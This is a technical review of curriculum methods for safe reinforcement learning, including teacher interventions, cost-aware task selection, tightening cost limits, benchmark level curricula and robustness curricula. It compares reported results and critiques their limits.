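The lake was a ten-by-ten grid on which the student slipped sideways in 20% of its moves. Two soft resets moved the student one step back when it came within one or two tiles of a hole, and a hard reset sent it back to the start. New students trained under the learned curriculum never failed in training, and afterwards they reached the goal in 96% of episodes without help. Students without a teacher failed about 3,076 times each during training and then reached the goal in 77% of episodes.

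The learned curriculum began with a soft reset and then switched to the hard one. This order helped because each type of reset had a weakness when used alone. With only the hard reset, students never learned to reach the goal because the teacher kept sending them back. The soft resets let students reach the goal, but also let them recover from mistakes that would have ended a real episode. Their success levelled off at 83% to 85%.

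In the other test, Lunar Lander, the student has to land a spacecraft on a flat pad surrounded by rugged ground that it can't sense. The interventions keep the spacecraft inside a narrow or a wide funnel above the pad. A learned curriculum that started with the narrow funnel and switched to the wide one cut failures in training from 1,251 to 1.7 per student. Success rates after training were almost the same, at 89.2% with the curriculum and 88.5% without a teacher.

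The curriculum did not make the final policy safer. In one evaluation without the teacher, students from the learned curriculum failed in 10.5% of landings, compared with 7.9% for students that had trained without help. Crash rates were also higher after the curriculum for students with noisy sensors and students with smaller networks, though all these differences are small.

For those two groups, the teacher reused the switching rule it had learned on ordinary students, and the rule again reduced training failures from over a thousand to two or three. This is evidence that a curriculum can transfer to new kinds of student, but the task was the same throughout, so the experiment did not test whether a trained policy stays safe in a new environment.

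The failure counts also leave out the test runs of finished students. Turchetta and colleagues describe a way to run these tests under a protective intervention, but in their experiments the students acted without help, and about one in ten Lunar Lander landings failed. On physical machines, those crashes would count too. As a way around this, they suggest learning the curriculum in simulation and then using it to train physical agents.

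A re-implementation casts doubt on how much the learned order adds. In *An Interactive Introduction to Curriculum Induction*, Sextro and Loos repeated the frozen-lake experiment and added two rules that need no learning. One always moves the student a fixed number of steps back, and the other moves it further back as training goes on.

| Training on the frozen lake | Success after training, Turchetta and colleagues | Success after training, Sextro and Loos | Failures in training |
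|---|---|---|---|
| Learned curriculum | 96% | 74% | 0 in both |
| Soft reset, one tile from a hole | 85% | 82% | 0 in both |
| Hard reset | 0% | 0% | 0 in both |
| Always six steps back | not tried | 92% | 0 |
| More steps back over time | not tried | 89% | 0 |
| No teacher | 77% | 64% | 3,076 and 3,673 |

Always moving the student back six steps, with no staging, beat both the learned curriculum and the rule that grew stricter. The comparison somewhat favours the simple rules, because Sextro and Loos picked the best number of steps after trying several on the same map, while the learned curriculum was limited to the original resets. But the ranking was the same on a larger map, with success rates of 93%, 89% and 88%. Every supervised student avoided failure in training, as the proof implies, so all of the safety here came from the interventions.

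CISR therefore depends on a teacher that can recognise danger and intervene in time. Sextro and Loos found trigger states harder to define than resets. On a grid, a designer can count tiles to the nearest hole, but in a continuous or partly visible environment the designer may not know which states are one step from danger. Wide trigger zones only partly solve this, because they can block the only route to the goal.

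More recent work withdraws help on a fixed schedule. *RBGA* (2026), a method for teaching robots dexterous manipulation, lets an existing guide policy share control and reduces its share to zero over training. It also accounts for how much of the episode's cost budget is left. With this budget rule, the agent met its cost limit earlier in training than without it, and earned no less reward. Both versions used the same schedule, so the test doesn't show how much the gradual withdrawal contributed.

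### Tasks: keeping goals out of the hazards

Where no teacher can step in, a curriculum can still select tasks that keep the agent away from danger. A curriculum based only on reward may instead select tasks that lead the agent into it. Koprulu and colleagues show this in the simulated safety-maze, where an agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach goals along the top row. Hazards lie in between, and the safe route goes along the bottom and up the right-hand side. The context is the goal's position and its tolerance, which is how close the agent has to get to count as reaching it.

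The experiments tested CURROT, a 2022 method by Klink and colleagues that starts with easy goals and moves them towards the target distribution as fast as the agent's reward allows. CURROT measures progress by the Wasserstein distance, which is like the least effort needed to reshape one heap of sand into another, where effort depends on how far the sand moves. For two single goals, it is the straight-line distance between them.

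This distance does not account for hazards. Suppose the target is a goal at the top of the maze. A goal directly below it, in the middle of the hazards, is 8 units away. A harmless goal 8 units to the right of that one is √(8² + 8²), or about 11.3, units from the target. CURROT therefore picks the goal in the hazards if the agent can earn enough reward there. The agent then has to enter the hazards or give up the goal, and neither teaches it the safe route.

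SCG, the method that Koprulu and colleagues propose, adds a condition on cost. After each batch of episodes, it looks for the next mix of contexts ϱ that solves

minimise W(ϱ, φ)  subject to  J_R(x) ≥ ζ and J_C(x) ≤ D̃ for every context x in ϱ, and W(ϱ, ϱ₊) ≤ ε

W is the Wasserstein distance, φ is the target distribution, and J_R(x) and J_C(x) are the reward and cost predicted for context x from stored episodes. ζ is the minimum reward allowed for a context, and D̃ is the maximum cost. ϱ₊ is a mix built from contexts in which the agent has recently done well, so the last condition keeps each step small. CURROT solves the same optimization problem without the cost condition.

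An untrained agent may meet neither threshold anywhere, so SCG changes what counts as doing well in three phases:

1. **Low cost.** A context is successful if its cost is no higher than the median among stored successes. This phase lasts until the median falls to D̃.
2. **High reward.** The program compares rewards with the median in the same way, until the median reward reaches ζ.
3. **Approach to the target.** A context now has to meet both thresholds, and the program moves the mix towards the target distribution.

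Here is an example of an update during the low-cost phase in the safety-maze. The thresholds (D̃ = 0.25, ζ = 0.6 and ε = 1.25) come from the experiment, but the episode costs are invented.

The program draws 40 contexts, the agent tries each one, and PPO-Lagrangian updates the policy. Suppose three of the episodes have costs of 0, 0.5 and 1.5, and the median cost among stored successes is 1. The first two contexts count as successes and the third as a failure. To build ϱ₊, the program centres a bell curve on each success and weights it by how far that context's cost is below the median. This distance is 1 for the first context and 0.5 for the second, so the harmless first context gets twice the weight.

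The width of each curve is 2 × (cost − D̃)/(highest cost so far − D̃), with a minimum of 0.001. If D̃ is 0.25 and the highest cost so far is 4.25, a goal with a cost of 0.5 gets a width of 2 × 0.25/4 = 0.125, and a goal with a cost of 0.25 or less gets the minimum. The program therefore keeps harmless goals almost unchanged and tries more variation around goals with higher costs. It then solves the optimisation problem, which moves the goals towards the top row by at most 1.25. It leaves out any goal with a predicted cost above 0.25, the cost of one step in the hazards.

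Koprulu and colleagues tested SCG in the safety-maze and two more realistic domains. In safety-goal, a simulated car drives to a goal using lidar readings, and in safety-push, the robot pushes a box to the goal past a dead end that can trap it. The cost limit was zero in all three. They compared SCG with five existing curriculum methods, including CURROT, and three baselines. One baseline trained on the target distribution from the start, another replaced CURROT's condition on reward with one on cost, and the last ran CURROT on reward minus cost. Every method used PPO-Lagrangian and was run with ten seeds in the maze and five in each other domain, which is few for ranking nine methods.

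SCG was the only method whose median policy had zero cost and the highest success rate in all three domains. In each domain, it also had the lowest constraint violation regret among the methods that matched those results. CURROT also reached zero cost and 100% success in the maze, but with much higher regret during training.

SCG did not always have the lowest regret. In the maze, training without a curriculum had the lowest, and the two modified versions of CURROT did about as well as SCG or better. But these methods didn't reliably learn to reach the goals, and an agent that stays still accumulates no regret. In the other domains, training without a curriculum had some of the highest regret.

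The loophole in the measure also affects the maze results. When Koprulu and colleagues calculated regret on the target distribution instead of the training contexts, SCG's regret was the last to level off, which they attribute to SCG moving on only once behaviour is safe. This delay does no harm if the robot stays on the curriculum's tasks until training ends, but it would matter if someone deployed the policy early.

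SCG was also tested in safety-push with parts removed. Without the high-reward phase, regret stayed as low as in the full method, but learning was a little slower. Without the low-cost phase, regret rose slightly and several runs ended with an unsafe policy. Regret was highest without either phase, even though that version kept the cost condition in its optimisation problem, so the condition alone doesn't account for SCG's results. The optimisation program also needs time to find contexts in which the agent is already safe or successful.

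A stricter threshold did not reliably help. Halving D̃ from 1 to 0.5 in safety-push could reduce regret, but results varied more between runs, and several final policies had a cost above zero. Several settings came from a search over values in each domain. Anyone running such a search on a physical robot would also have to count the violations in the trial runs.

The poor results without a curriculum might be due to PPO-Lagrangian rather than the missing curriculum. To check this, Koprulu and colleagues trained three other constrained algorithms directly on the target distribution in safety-push. These also had high regret and failed to learn the task in several runs. A bigger reservation is that all the domains place hazards where they cause problems for a reward-only curriculum. SCG's advantage could be much smaller where the direct path from easy to hard tasks is harmless.

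SCG also gives no guarantee about how much regret builds up. If the initial contexts are dangerous, the agent may need many updates to find safe ones and may violate the limit in the meantime. Koprulu and colleagues suggest combining SCG with an algorithm that guarantees safety during training.

The generalisation test covered only the target distribution. Goals were placed at points across the target area, with the smallest tolerance, and each was checked separately. The policies reached them at zero cost, except for some goals just above the hazards in safety-goal. This is stronger evidence than an average, which can be low even when one context is dangerous. But the contexts varied only the goal, so the test didn't include new hazard layouts or altered dynamics.

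### The cost limit: tightening and loosening

A curriculum can also keep the tasks fixed and change the cost limit. In *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025) start with a loose limit and tighten it. Their constraint is stricter than a CMDP's because the agent receives an episode's reward only if that episode's cost is within the limit, so low cost in one episode can't offset high cost in another. An untrained agent almost never succeeds within a tight limit, which leaves it with little reward to learn from.

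Their method, CURLTRAC, adjusts the budget to the agent's performance. At each step it picks the training budget α that solves

minimise (α − α*)²  subject to  V(π, α) ≥ min(β, V(π, no limit))

α* is the final budget, V(π, α) is the average reward of the current policy under budget α, and β is a performance threshold, 0.5 in the main experiments. In other words, the budget is as tight as it can be while the agent still earns a reward about half the time. If the agent can't do that even without a limit, the program asks only for the best it can currently achieve.

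Suppose an agent reached its goal in ten stored episodes, with costs of 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9. Four of the ten would earn the reward with a budget of 2, and five would with a budget of 3, so the program sets α to 3. As the agent learns to avoid costs, the same rule gives a lower budget. Raising the budget never removes a reward, so the program can find α by binary search using only the stored episodes.

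Tzannetos and colleagues prove that this can greatly reduce training in a simple case. The agent walks down a binary tree, choosing left or right at each of H levels, and only the leftmost of the 2^H end points is within the final budget. If the agent trains with the final budget from the start, it needs 2^H random attempts on average to get its first reward. With the curriculum, the first budget allows any end point in the left half, so half the attempts succeed and the agent learns to turn left at the top. It learns the second turn under the next budget, and so on down the tree. The number of attempts then grows in proportion to H³.

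With a 5% chance of error, the formula gives about 2,750 attempts for 12 levels, compared with 4,096 without the curriculum, and about 12,400 for 20 levels, compared with more than a million. However, the guarantee applies only to each turn separately. With 12 levels, it ensures that the agent turns left at least 85% of the time at each level. An agent that only just managed this would reach the right end point in 0.85^12, or about 14%, of attempts. That is still far more often than a random agent would, and it gives enough reward for ordinary training to continue.

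In experiments on this tree and on grids with lava that the agent had to avoid completely, CURLTRAC did better under the final budget than training with that budget from the start, with random budgets or with no budget. The results were similar with PPO and with a wide range of values for β. The experiments measured success under the final budget, not how often the agent stepped on lava during training. A loose initial budget permits early violations, so CURLTRAC may well increase the number of lava steps during training.

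The largest experiments use the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in a language model's written reasoning as the cost. The model earns a reward only if it solves a mathematical problem within its token budget. On one set of short arithmetic problems, a small Qwen model's final budget was a tenth of its original answer length. The model answered 74% of problems correctly within that budget when trained with CURLTRAC, compared with 59% when trained at the final budget throughout and 69% when trained with a method that penalises length. In three other combinations of model and problem set, training at the final budget throughout never produced a correct answer within it, while CURLTRAC scored between 53% and 63%.

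The answers became extremely short. Asked for the price of a $100 dog grooming after a 30% discount, one model at first explained its steps in full sentences, but by the end of training it wrote just "100*.7=70" and the answer. On a laptop, the Qwen model's average answer fell from 138 tokens to 3, and its response time from 7.5 seconds to 0.6. Its accuracy fell only from 77% to 74%, but the same model reached 91% when trained without a limit, so the limit reduced accuracy by 17 percentage points. Because the limit applied to answer length rather than harm, the experiment provides evidence about the schedule but not about safety.

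Several safe reinforcement learning methods also tighten the limit over time, but without adapting to the agent's performance. *Safety Modulation* (2025) starts with a multiple of the limit and lowers it linearly. With a limit of 25 and a starting multiple of 2, lowered over 100 rounds, the agent would be allowed a cost of 50 at first, 37.5 after 50 rounds and 25 from round 100. The paper's reasons are that early cost predictions are unreliable and can lead to excessive penalties, and that an agent under a strict limit may settle for the first safe behaviour it finds. *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) relaxes the constraint early on for similar reasons, and reports higher reward than its baselines at the same final limit in Safety Gym and a similar benchmark.

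In a Lagrangian method, a large initial gap between cost and limit can make the multiplier swing. Tightening the limit gradually can also reduce these swings. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) gives the multiplier a moving target that starts at the agent's current cost and falls smoothly to the limit.

*PACT* (2026) trains a robot that already has useful skills to be safer. Imposing the full constraints at once can change the robot's behaviour so much that it enters situations its training never covered and loses its skills. In that case, training itself causes a distribution shift. To avoid this, *PACT* scales the constraint multipliers from zero to full strength in stages and keeps each new policy close to the previous one.

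All these methods accept more violations early in training. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, do the reverse with Simmer, which starts with a low cost budget and raises it. They had noticed that lower budgets usually led to smaller bursts of cost at the start of training. In Safety Gym, they raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. Simmer also gives the policy the budget remaining in the current episode, so a robot can take a shortcut if it has used none of its budget but go the long way round if it has used most of it.

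Compared with the PID version of PPO-Lagrangian, Simmer earned similar rewards over five seeds and generally had a lower cost rate. The schedule may not explain all of this improvement, because the PID version was not given its remaining budget. On a pendulum task, giving the policy this information alone removed almost all violations of the average limit, even with a fixed budget. Simmer also needed more training data, since the agent in effect learns a series of policies. It reduced the initial burst of violations but did not eliminate it, and Sootla and colleagues see no way to do so without further assumptions about the environment.

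A theoretical argument for starting with a strict cost limit is that the agent's early estimates are poor, so a policy that appears to meet the limit may exceed it. Zuo and colleagues therefore subtract a safety margin from the limit. If the limit is 25 and the margin is 5, the agent aims for 20 and stays within the limit even if its estimate is too low by 5. The margin shrinks as the agent collects data, but no faster than the estimation errors do.

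They prove that the total violation, counted so that safe episodes don't offset unsafe ones, then stays nearly constant however long training lasts. For earlier algorithms of the same type, the best bound grew about sevenfold with every tenfold increase in episodes. The algorithm gives up reward in exchange, and their bound on the lost reward still grows almost that fast. The proof covers small problems with a finite number of states, and it assumes that some policy meets the limit by some margin.

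A strict start is feasible only if the agent can still learn under the strict limit. Sootla and colleagues assume that it can at every budget in their schedule, and a Lagrangian method helps because the agent still receives reward when it breaks the limit. Under the all-or-nothing rule of Tzannetos and colleagues, a strict start can leave the agent with no reward at all. A strict start with a Lagrangian method is therefore the more natural choice on a physical robot, where early violations do damage. In a simulator, early violations are harmless, so a loose start has little downside. The experiments used different tasks and measures, so they don't show which direction produces the safer final policy, even under training conditions.

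## Benchmark comparisons: training through fixed difficulty levels

SCG and CURLTRAC monitor the agent and adjust its next tasks or its cost limit to what it can do. A simpler option is to train for a fixed number of steps on each of a benchmark's built-in difficulty levels in turn. This doesn't need a teacher that detects danger or the cost predictions that Koprulu and colleagues use to select tasks.

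### Four tasks in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues tested a three-level curriculum on four CRAX tasks, training each agent for 500 million steps in total. The curriculum agents spent a third of the steps on each level and kept their network weights from one level to the next. The direct agents spent all their steps on Level 3. Another group, called transfer, spent half the steps on Level 3 with plain PPO, which ignores cost, and the other half with a safe algorithm that started from PPO's weights. They compared the agents' reward and cost on Level 3, where the cost limit was 25 per episode. Direct agents had three times as much practice on Level 3 as curriculum agents, so the curriculum could show a benefit only if training on the earlier levels more than made up for the difference.

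In Point Goal, a robot has to reach a goal among hazards. In Reacher Reach, an arm with two joints has to bring its tip to a target, and each hazard that any part of the arm crosses adds to the cost. In Walker Pathway, a two-legged robot walks along a path, and the cost of stepping in a hazard increases with how deep the foot lands. In Humanoid Height, a humanoid robot has to move forward while crouching below a maximum height.

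| Task | Change from Level 1 to Level 3 | Cost of PPO-Lagrangian after direct training | Curriculum compared with direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | Solid obstacles join the hazards, and the goals shrink | 18.8 | No improvement |
| Reacher Reach | 4, then 7, then 10 hazards | 23.1 | Better for all methods but the PID version |
| Walker Pathway | Gaps between hazards of at most 6, then 4, then 2 metres | 14.8 | Better |
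| Humanoid Height | Maximum height of 1.30, then 1.15, then 1.00 metres | 6.2 | Better |

In the first three tasks, the surroundings become more dangerous. In Humanoid Height, the surroundings stay the same but the rule becomes stricter, like the tightening cost limits in the previous section.

The levels are not always in order of difficulty for the agent. P3O, a method that raises its penalty on cost while the agent exceeds the limit, earned a reward of 33.6 when trained on Level 1 of Point Goal, 64.1 on Level 2 and 56.0 on Level 3. In Humanoid Height, the PID version of PPO-Lagrangian earned 3,717 on Level 1, 1,087 on Level 2 and 2,658 on Level 3, so Level 2 was its hardest, judged by reward.

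### Too cautious, or not skilled enough?

Tomilin and colleagues suggest that direct training on Level 3 often fails because constraint violations dominate the agent's exploration and it rarely makes progress. They also describe the directly trained policies in Walker Pathway as overly conservative because they left much of their cost limit unused. The costs in the table fit this explanation for two tasks. PPO-Lagrangian's cost was only 14.8 in Walker Pathway and 6.2 in Humanoid Height, against a limit of 25, and the curriculum helped in both. In Point Goal, where the curriculum didn't help, most of the safe algorithms already had costs between 23 and 27.

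If an agent's cost stays at 6.2, below the limit, its Lagrange multiplier eventually falls to zero. From then on, the agent trains like plain PPO, with no penalty for taking more risk. Its reward is then low because it hasn't found a better policy, not because the constraint is still holding it back.

Better policies were possible in Walker Pathway. On Level 3, an agent that subtracted cost from reward at a fixed weight got a reward of 4,303 with a cost of 8.9, while PPO-Lagrangian got 2,076 with a cost of 14.8. A low cost in this task may even mean that the walker is falling, because a fall ends the episode before it can meet more hazards.

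One possible explanation is that early penalties discourage the walker from moving before it has learned to walk, and that it doesn't recover once the penalties are gone. Level 1, with its wider gaps, would let it learn to walk first. The transfer agents provide a partial test of this conjecture, since they learned the task on Level 3 before any constraint applied. In Walker Pathway, transfer improved on direct training, as expected under this explanation. In Humanoid Height, the curriculum improved on direct training but transfer didn't, so learning to move first was not enough there. A humanoid that has learned to move upright may have to relearn its gait to crouch, whereas Level 1 requires a slight crouch from the start.

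Transfer failed badly in Reacher Reach, where every method except FOCOPS exceeded the cost limit afterwards. FOCOPS keeps each new policy close to the previous one while bounding its expected cost. Transfer may have failed because the safe algorithm had too much unsafe behaviour to undo. After full training on Level 3, plain PPO had a cost of 37 in Walker Pathway, 54 in Humanoid Height, 106 in Reacher Reach and 193 in Point Goal. Transfer helped only in the task where PPO's cost was closest to the limit, though four tasks are too few to establish a pattern.

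Reacher Reach also doesn't fit the explanation based on unused allowance. Most safe algorithms had costs between 20 and 25 after direct training, and the curriculum still improved their results. Perhaps ten hazards block so many of the arm's movements that the agent seldom reaches the target by chance, while with four hazards it can learn to reach the target before it has to learn detours. The experiments did not test this.

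### Two tasks in HASARD

*HASARD*, the camera-based benchmark, includes a similar experiment with the PID version of PPO-Lagrangian. In Remedy Rush, one of its video game tasks, the agent collects health items and has to avoid harmful ones. Between Level 1 and Level 3, health vials decrease from 30 to 10 and harmful items increase from 40 to 80. From Level 2, the lights also go out periodically, and the agent can see in the dark only if it finds night-vision goggles.

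In Collateral Damage, the agent stands still and fires rockets at moving targets, and harm to neutral bystanders counts as cost. By Level 3, there are two targets instead of four, moving twice as fast, and six bystanders instead of four. The targets and bystanders are also further away, so the agent must predict their movements over a longer rocket flight.

The curriculum agents trained for 100 million steps on each level, and the direct agents trained for 300 million on Level 3. The table also includes two results from elsewhere in the paper: a longer direct run from the main experiments and a human player's average over ten episodes.

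| Result on Level 3 | Remedy Rush: reward | Remedy Rush: cost | Collateral Damage: reward | Collateral Damage: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, 300 million steps | 6.65 | 3.89 | 11.46 | 5.29 |
| Curriculum, 300 million steps | 18.82 | 4.90 | 15.32 | 5.22 |
| Direct, 500 million steps | 13.51 | 5.14 | 14.51 | 4.97 |
| Human player | 36.91 | 4.22 | 16.40 | 4.99 |

The curriculum nearly tripled the reward in Remedy Rush and raised it by a third in Collateral Damage. Cost rose in Remedy Rush and fell little, if at all, in Collateral Damage. The benefit was higher reward at a similar level of safety.

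In Collateral Damage, the curriculum seems mainly to have saved training time, because another 200 million steps of direct training made up about four-fifths of the difference. In Remedy Rush, the curriculum agent was still 39% ahead of the longer direct run, but it earned only about half as much as the human player. On the dark levels, none of the standard methods learned to look for the goggles first, and the results don't show whether the curriculum agent did.

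The experiment also used only two of the benchmark's six tasks, chosen because the agent's reward dropped sharply between levels and they were therefore expected to benefit most from a curriculum. The results show that a curriculum can help a lot, but not how often it will.

According to *HASARD*, the curriculum makes exploration easier and prevents overly cautious behaviour. Maps of the agent's movements on Level 1 of Remedy Rush illustrate this caution. The agent first wandered at random, then collected items greedily at a high cost, then restricted its movements to reduce the cost, and only later learned to collect many items safely. An agent trained directly on Level 3, where there are eight harmful items for every health vial, might get stuck in the restricted phase, while a curriculum agent would start Level 3 with a policy that had already got past it. This is a guess, because the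 maps show only direct training on Level 1.

Stricter rules made the problem worse. In a version where any violation ends the episode or erases most of the agent's progress, PPO-Lagrangian earned almost no reward in five of the six tasks, even on Level 1, and mostly did nothing. *HASARD* suggests, as future research, a curriculum that gradually lowers the cost budget to zero.

### Violations along the way

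The benchmark results above describe the finished policy. In *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning* (2025), Toonen and Simão also measured constraint violation regret during training. They designed seven navigation tasks by hand, in which an agent has to reach a goal while hazards increasingly get in its way. The cost limit of 5 was low enough that crossing the centre of a hazard would exceed it.

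Toonen and Simão divided training time unevenly between the tasks. The agent changed tasks at epochs 10, 20, 40, 100, 300 and 700, with 1,000 steps per epoch, so it spent 10,000 steps on the first task and 400,000 on the sixth. They reasoned that harder tasks need more time, and that an agent that trains for too long on an easy task may overfit to it and then behave unsafely on the next one.

They first trained six safe algorithms with and without the curriculum, using the fifth task as the target. Most had lower regret with the curriculum and earned about the same reward. Without it, only two of the six had lower regret than plain PPO. But final costs were mostly similar with and without the curriculum. In two cases the curriculum version ended with a higher cost, although both versions were far above the limit by then.

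An adaptive version let the agent move on after a set number of epochs in which it completed an episode and its expected cost was low enough. With PPO-Lagrangian, this gave lower regret than either the fixed schedule or direct training, mostly because cost spiked less early in training, when an agent trained directly on the target task runs into its hazards. Both curricula earned slightly less reward than direct training. On the seventh and hardest task, fewer than 30% of evaluation episodes reached the goal within the cost limit, however the agent was trained.

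The adaptive rule also left many agents trained with FOCOPS or with CUP, another constrained algorithm, stuck before the final task. Because these agents never encounter the hardest hazards, the regret measure has the same loophole here as with SCG. The loophole matters less for PPO-Lagrangian, since most of its agents did reach the final task. Toonen and Simão suggest basing a better fixed schedule on the times when successful agents advanced, which would guarantee that every agent reaches the final task.

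### How many runs are enough

Two runs of the same algorithm can end very differently because the initial weights, the layouts and the actions the agent tries vary randomly. Researchers therefore repeat each run with several random seeds and report an average with a 95% confidence interval. Tomilin and colleagues measured how the width of this interval depends on the number of seeds in CRAX. On average, it extended about 90% of the mean in each direction with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On some tasks, one method seemed clearly better after the first few seeds, but results from further seeds contradicted this.

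Most experiments in CRAX use ten seeds, while *HASARD* uses five. If the 22% applied to the HASARD curriculum results, the curriculum's advantage of 12.2 in Remedy Rush would have an uncertainty of about ±4.4, which leaves a clear benefit. Its advantage of 3.9 in Collateral Damage would have an uncertainty of about ±4.2, so five seeds wouldn't be enough to rule out that the curriculum made no difference. These estimates are rough because the 22% is an average over other tasks, and the true intervals may be narrower or wider. Toonen and Simão don't state how many runs their averages cover, which makes their smaller differences hard to judge.

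Extra seeds can't correct for poor training settings. CRAX took its defaults from a library for locomotion without constraints, and Tomilin and colleagues later varied them one at a time on Level 1, with three seeds. In Reacher Reach, a larger bonus for random exploration raised the reward of PPO-Lagrangian from 38 to 117, while its cost stayed near the limit (25.6 before and 24.3 after). This fits the idea that safe agents stop exploring too soon. Better settings might also help direct training on Level 3 enough to remove some of the curriculum's advantage. A fair comparison would tune the settings for both methods, but the sweep did not cover Level 3 or the curriculum.

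All three comparisons also come from Eindhoven University of Technology and share some authors, so an independent replication would strengthen the evidence more than additional seeds would.

### Level 3 is still a training condition

The curriculum ends on Level 3 and direct training uses only Level 3, so all of these benchmark results are in-distribution. In CRAX, the reported rewards and costs even come from the training episodes. We can't infer from a higher reward on Level 3 whether the arm would stay within its limit among 15 hazards, or whether the walker would stay within its limit on a slippery path.

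The curriculum could improve or worsen results on such tests. Its agents have experienced three mixes of hazards instead of one, which might make their policies more adaptable. But they practised least on the densest hazards, and they may have forgotten what they learned on the earlier levels. Researchers could check for forgetting with little compute by running the finished policies on Level 1 again. To test robustness to distribution shift, they could train agents on Levels 1 and 2 only and then measure their cost on Level 3, much as Kwon and colleagues kept some patients out of training.

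## Experiments with curricula built for changed conditions

The benchmark curricula end on the same conditions as their tests. Other curricula aim to prepare an agent for conditions that differ from training. Some strengthen the training disturbances in stages, and others search for contexts in which the current policy does badly. Most of these experiments measure reward without a cost limit, so they can show whether an agent stays competent after a shift but not whether it stays safe.

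### Widening the robustness budget

A robust method trains a policy against the worst dynamics in a set, and the robustness budget ε determines the size of that set. In *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025) present DR-SPCRL, which raises ε as the agent learns to handle the dynamics in the set. DR-SPCRL has no cost function, so the worst dynamics are those that give the lowest reward.

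They measure the budget by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose a walking robot stumbles on 10% of its steps, and a step is worth 1 if the robot stays upright and 0 if it stumbles. The expected value of a step is then 0.9. With a budget of 0.1, the worst permitted dynamics raise the chance of a stumble to about 26%, and the expected value falls to 0.74. With a budget of 1, the target in the experiments, the chance of a stumble rises to 69% and the expected value falls to 0.31.

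This makes a fixed budget hard to choose. A robot that trains with a budget of 1 from the start learns as if it stumbled after two out of every three steps, before it can walk. With a very small budget, it learns to walk but gets little preparation for changed dynamics.

DR-SPCRL decides when to raise the budget by estimating what a further increase would cost in reward. The worst-case value of the next state can be written as

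max over β > 0 of { −β log E[exp(−V/β)] − βε }

where V is the value of the next state and the average E is over the normal dynamics. The last term shows what β means. If ε rises slightly, the worst-case value falls by β times the increase, so β is the price of robustness. It is a dual variable, like the multiplier λ in a Lagrangian method.

At a budget of 0.1, the value in the example falls at a rate of 0.88 per unit of budget, so raising the budget to 0.11 lowers the value by just under 0.009. If the robot learns to recover from stumbles, so that a stumble is worth 0.8 instead of 0, the rate drops to 0.18. A low rate means that the policy does almost as well whichever outcome occurs, so it can tolerate a larger budget.

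After each round of training, the program updates the budget:

ε ← ε + η × [ 2k(ε_max − ε) − γ/(1 − γ) × β̄ ]

ε_max is the target budget, k sets how strongly the rule pulls towards it, η is a small step size, and β̄ is the average price, which a neural network estimates. The factor γ/(1 − γ) adds up the price over future steps.

This example assumes a discount factor γ of 0.99, with k = 50 and η = 0.001. Only the target of 1 comes from the experiments. At a budget of 0.1, the pull toward the target is 100 × 0.9 = 90. The term subtracted from this pull includes the factor γ/(1 − γ), which is 99. For the robot that can't recover, that term is 99 × 0.88, or about 87, so the budget rises by only 0.001 × (90 − 87) = 0.003. For the robot that can recover, the term is about 18, so the budget rises by about 0.07.

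Under this rule, the budget usually settles below its target, because the pull shrinks to nothing as the budget approaches 1 while the price stays positive. The second robot's budget would level off at about 0.93. Satheesh and colleagues prove a corresponding limit on their guarantee. Part of the possible error at the target budget grows with the square of the price and doesn't shrink with longer training.

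The method was tested on four simulated robots (Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Humanoid), each with three standard learning algorithms and five seeds. The trained policies were then evaluated under three kinds of disturbance absent from training, each at five strengths: noise in the robot's readings, random actions in place of 10% to 50% of the chosen ones, and physical parameters rescaled by up to 10% at the weakest strength and up to 50% at the strongest. Across all robots and algorithms, this makes 180 out-of-distribution comparisons.

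The baselines were training without robustness, a fixed high budget, a linearly increasing budget, a random budget, and two adaptive schedules taken from other curriculum methods. Across all disturbances, DR-SPCRL's average return was 24.1% higher than that of the second-best method, and it came first or second in 154 of the 180 comparisons. The table gives some of the returns for agents trained with PPO.

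| Training | HalfCheetah, physics ±10% | HalfCheetah, physics ±50% | Walker2d, physics ±10% | Walker2d, physics ±50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robustness | 1,468 | 386 | 1,625 | 611 |
| Fixed budget | 1,517 | 478 | 477 | 293 |
| Linear rise | 1,167 | 134 | 896 | 512 |
| DR-SPCRL | 2,339 | 935 | 2,015 | 636 |

A linear rise did worse here than no robustness training, so going from easy to hard was not enough. As the physics changed more, DR-SPCRL's lead over plain PPO grew from 59% to 143% on HalfCheetah but shrank from 24% to 4% on Walker2d. The Walker2d result suggests that the curriculum mostly improved walking in general rather than robustness to change. DR-SPCRL also clearly lost in some cases, such as Hopper with DDPG, one of the other two algorithms, where random budgets beat it at every strength of physical change.

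The theory doesn't fully explain these gains. A budget of this type only allows changes to the probabilities of outcomes that already occur under the normal dynamics. These simulated robots are essentially deterministic, with one next state for each state and action, so there are no probabilities to shift and the exact penalty would be zero. The benefit probably depends on approximations in the implementation, such as errors in the estimated penalty.

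The experiments did not count falls or any other cost. A version with cost limits would need a separate penalty for the worst-case cost, since the conditions that are worst for reward may not be the worst for cost.

### Attacks that grow stronger

An earlier form of this curriculum uses deliberate attacks on what the agent sees. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, Wu and Vorobeychik (2022) trained agents to play four Atari games while an attacker slightly changed the brightness of the pixels in the image. The attacker can change every pixel, and picks the changes that make the agent play worst. At a strength of 10/255, each pixel's brightness can change by at most 10 of its 255 steps.

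The obvious curriculum starts with weak attacks and raises the strength by 1/255 at a time. This often failed. Adversarial training is unstable, and a bad run at one stage leaves the next stage with a poor starting policy. Their method, BCL, handles each stage as follows:

1. Starting from the best policy so far, the program trains several times at the current attack strength.
2. It tests each new policy with and without attacks and keeps the best one.
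3. In some versions, it then tries stronger attacks on this policy and skips the strengths that the policy already withstands.

The cleanest evidence that repeating runs helps comes from comparing two curricula with the same training method and starting policy. In the game BankHeist, under attacks of 10/255, the policy trained with the plain curriculum scored 60 points. The policy trained by keeping the best of up to three runs at each stage scored 1,224, about the same as without an attack. Allowing BCL to skip stages could also help. In BankHeist at 15/255, a version that did so scored 587, compared with 251 for one that went through every stage.

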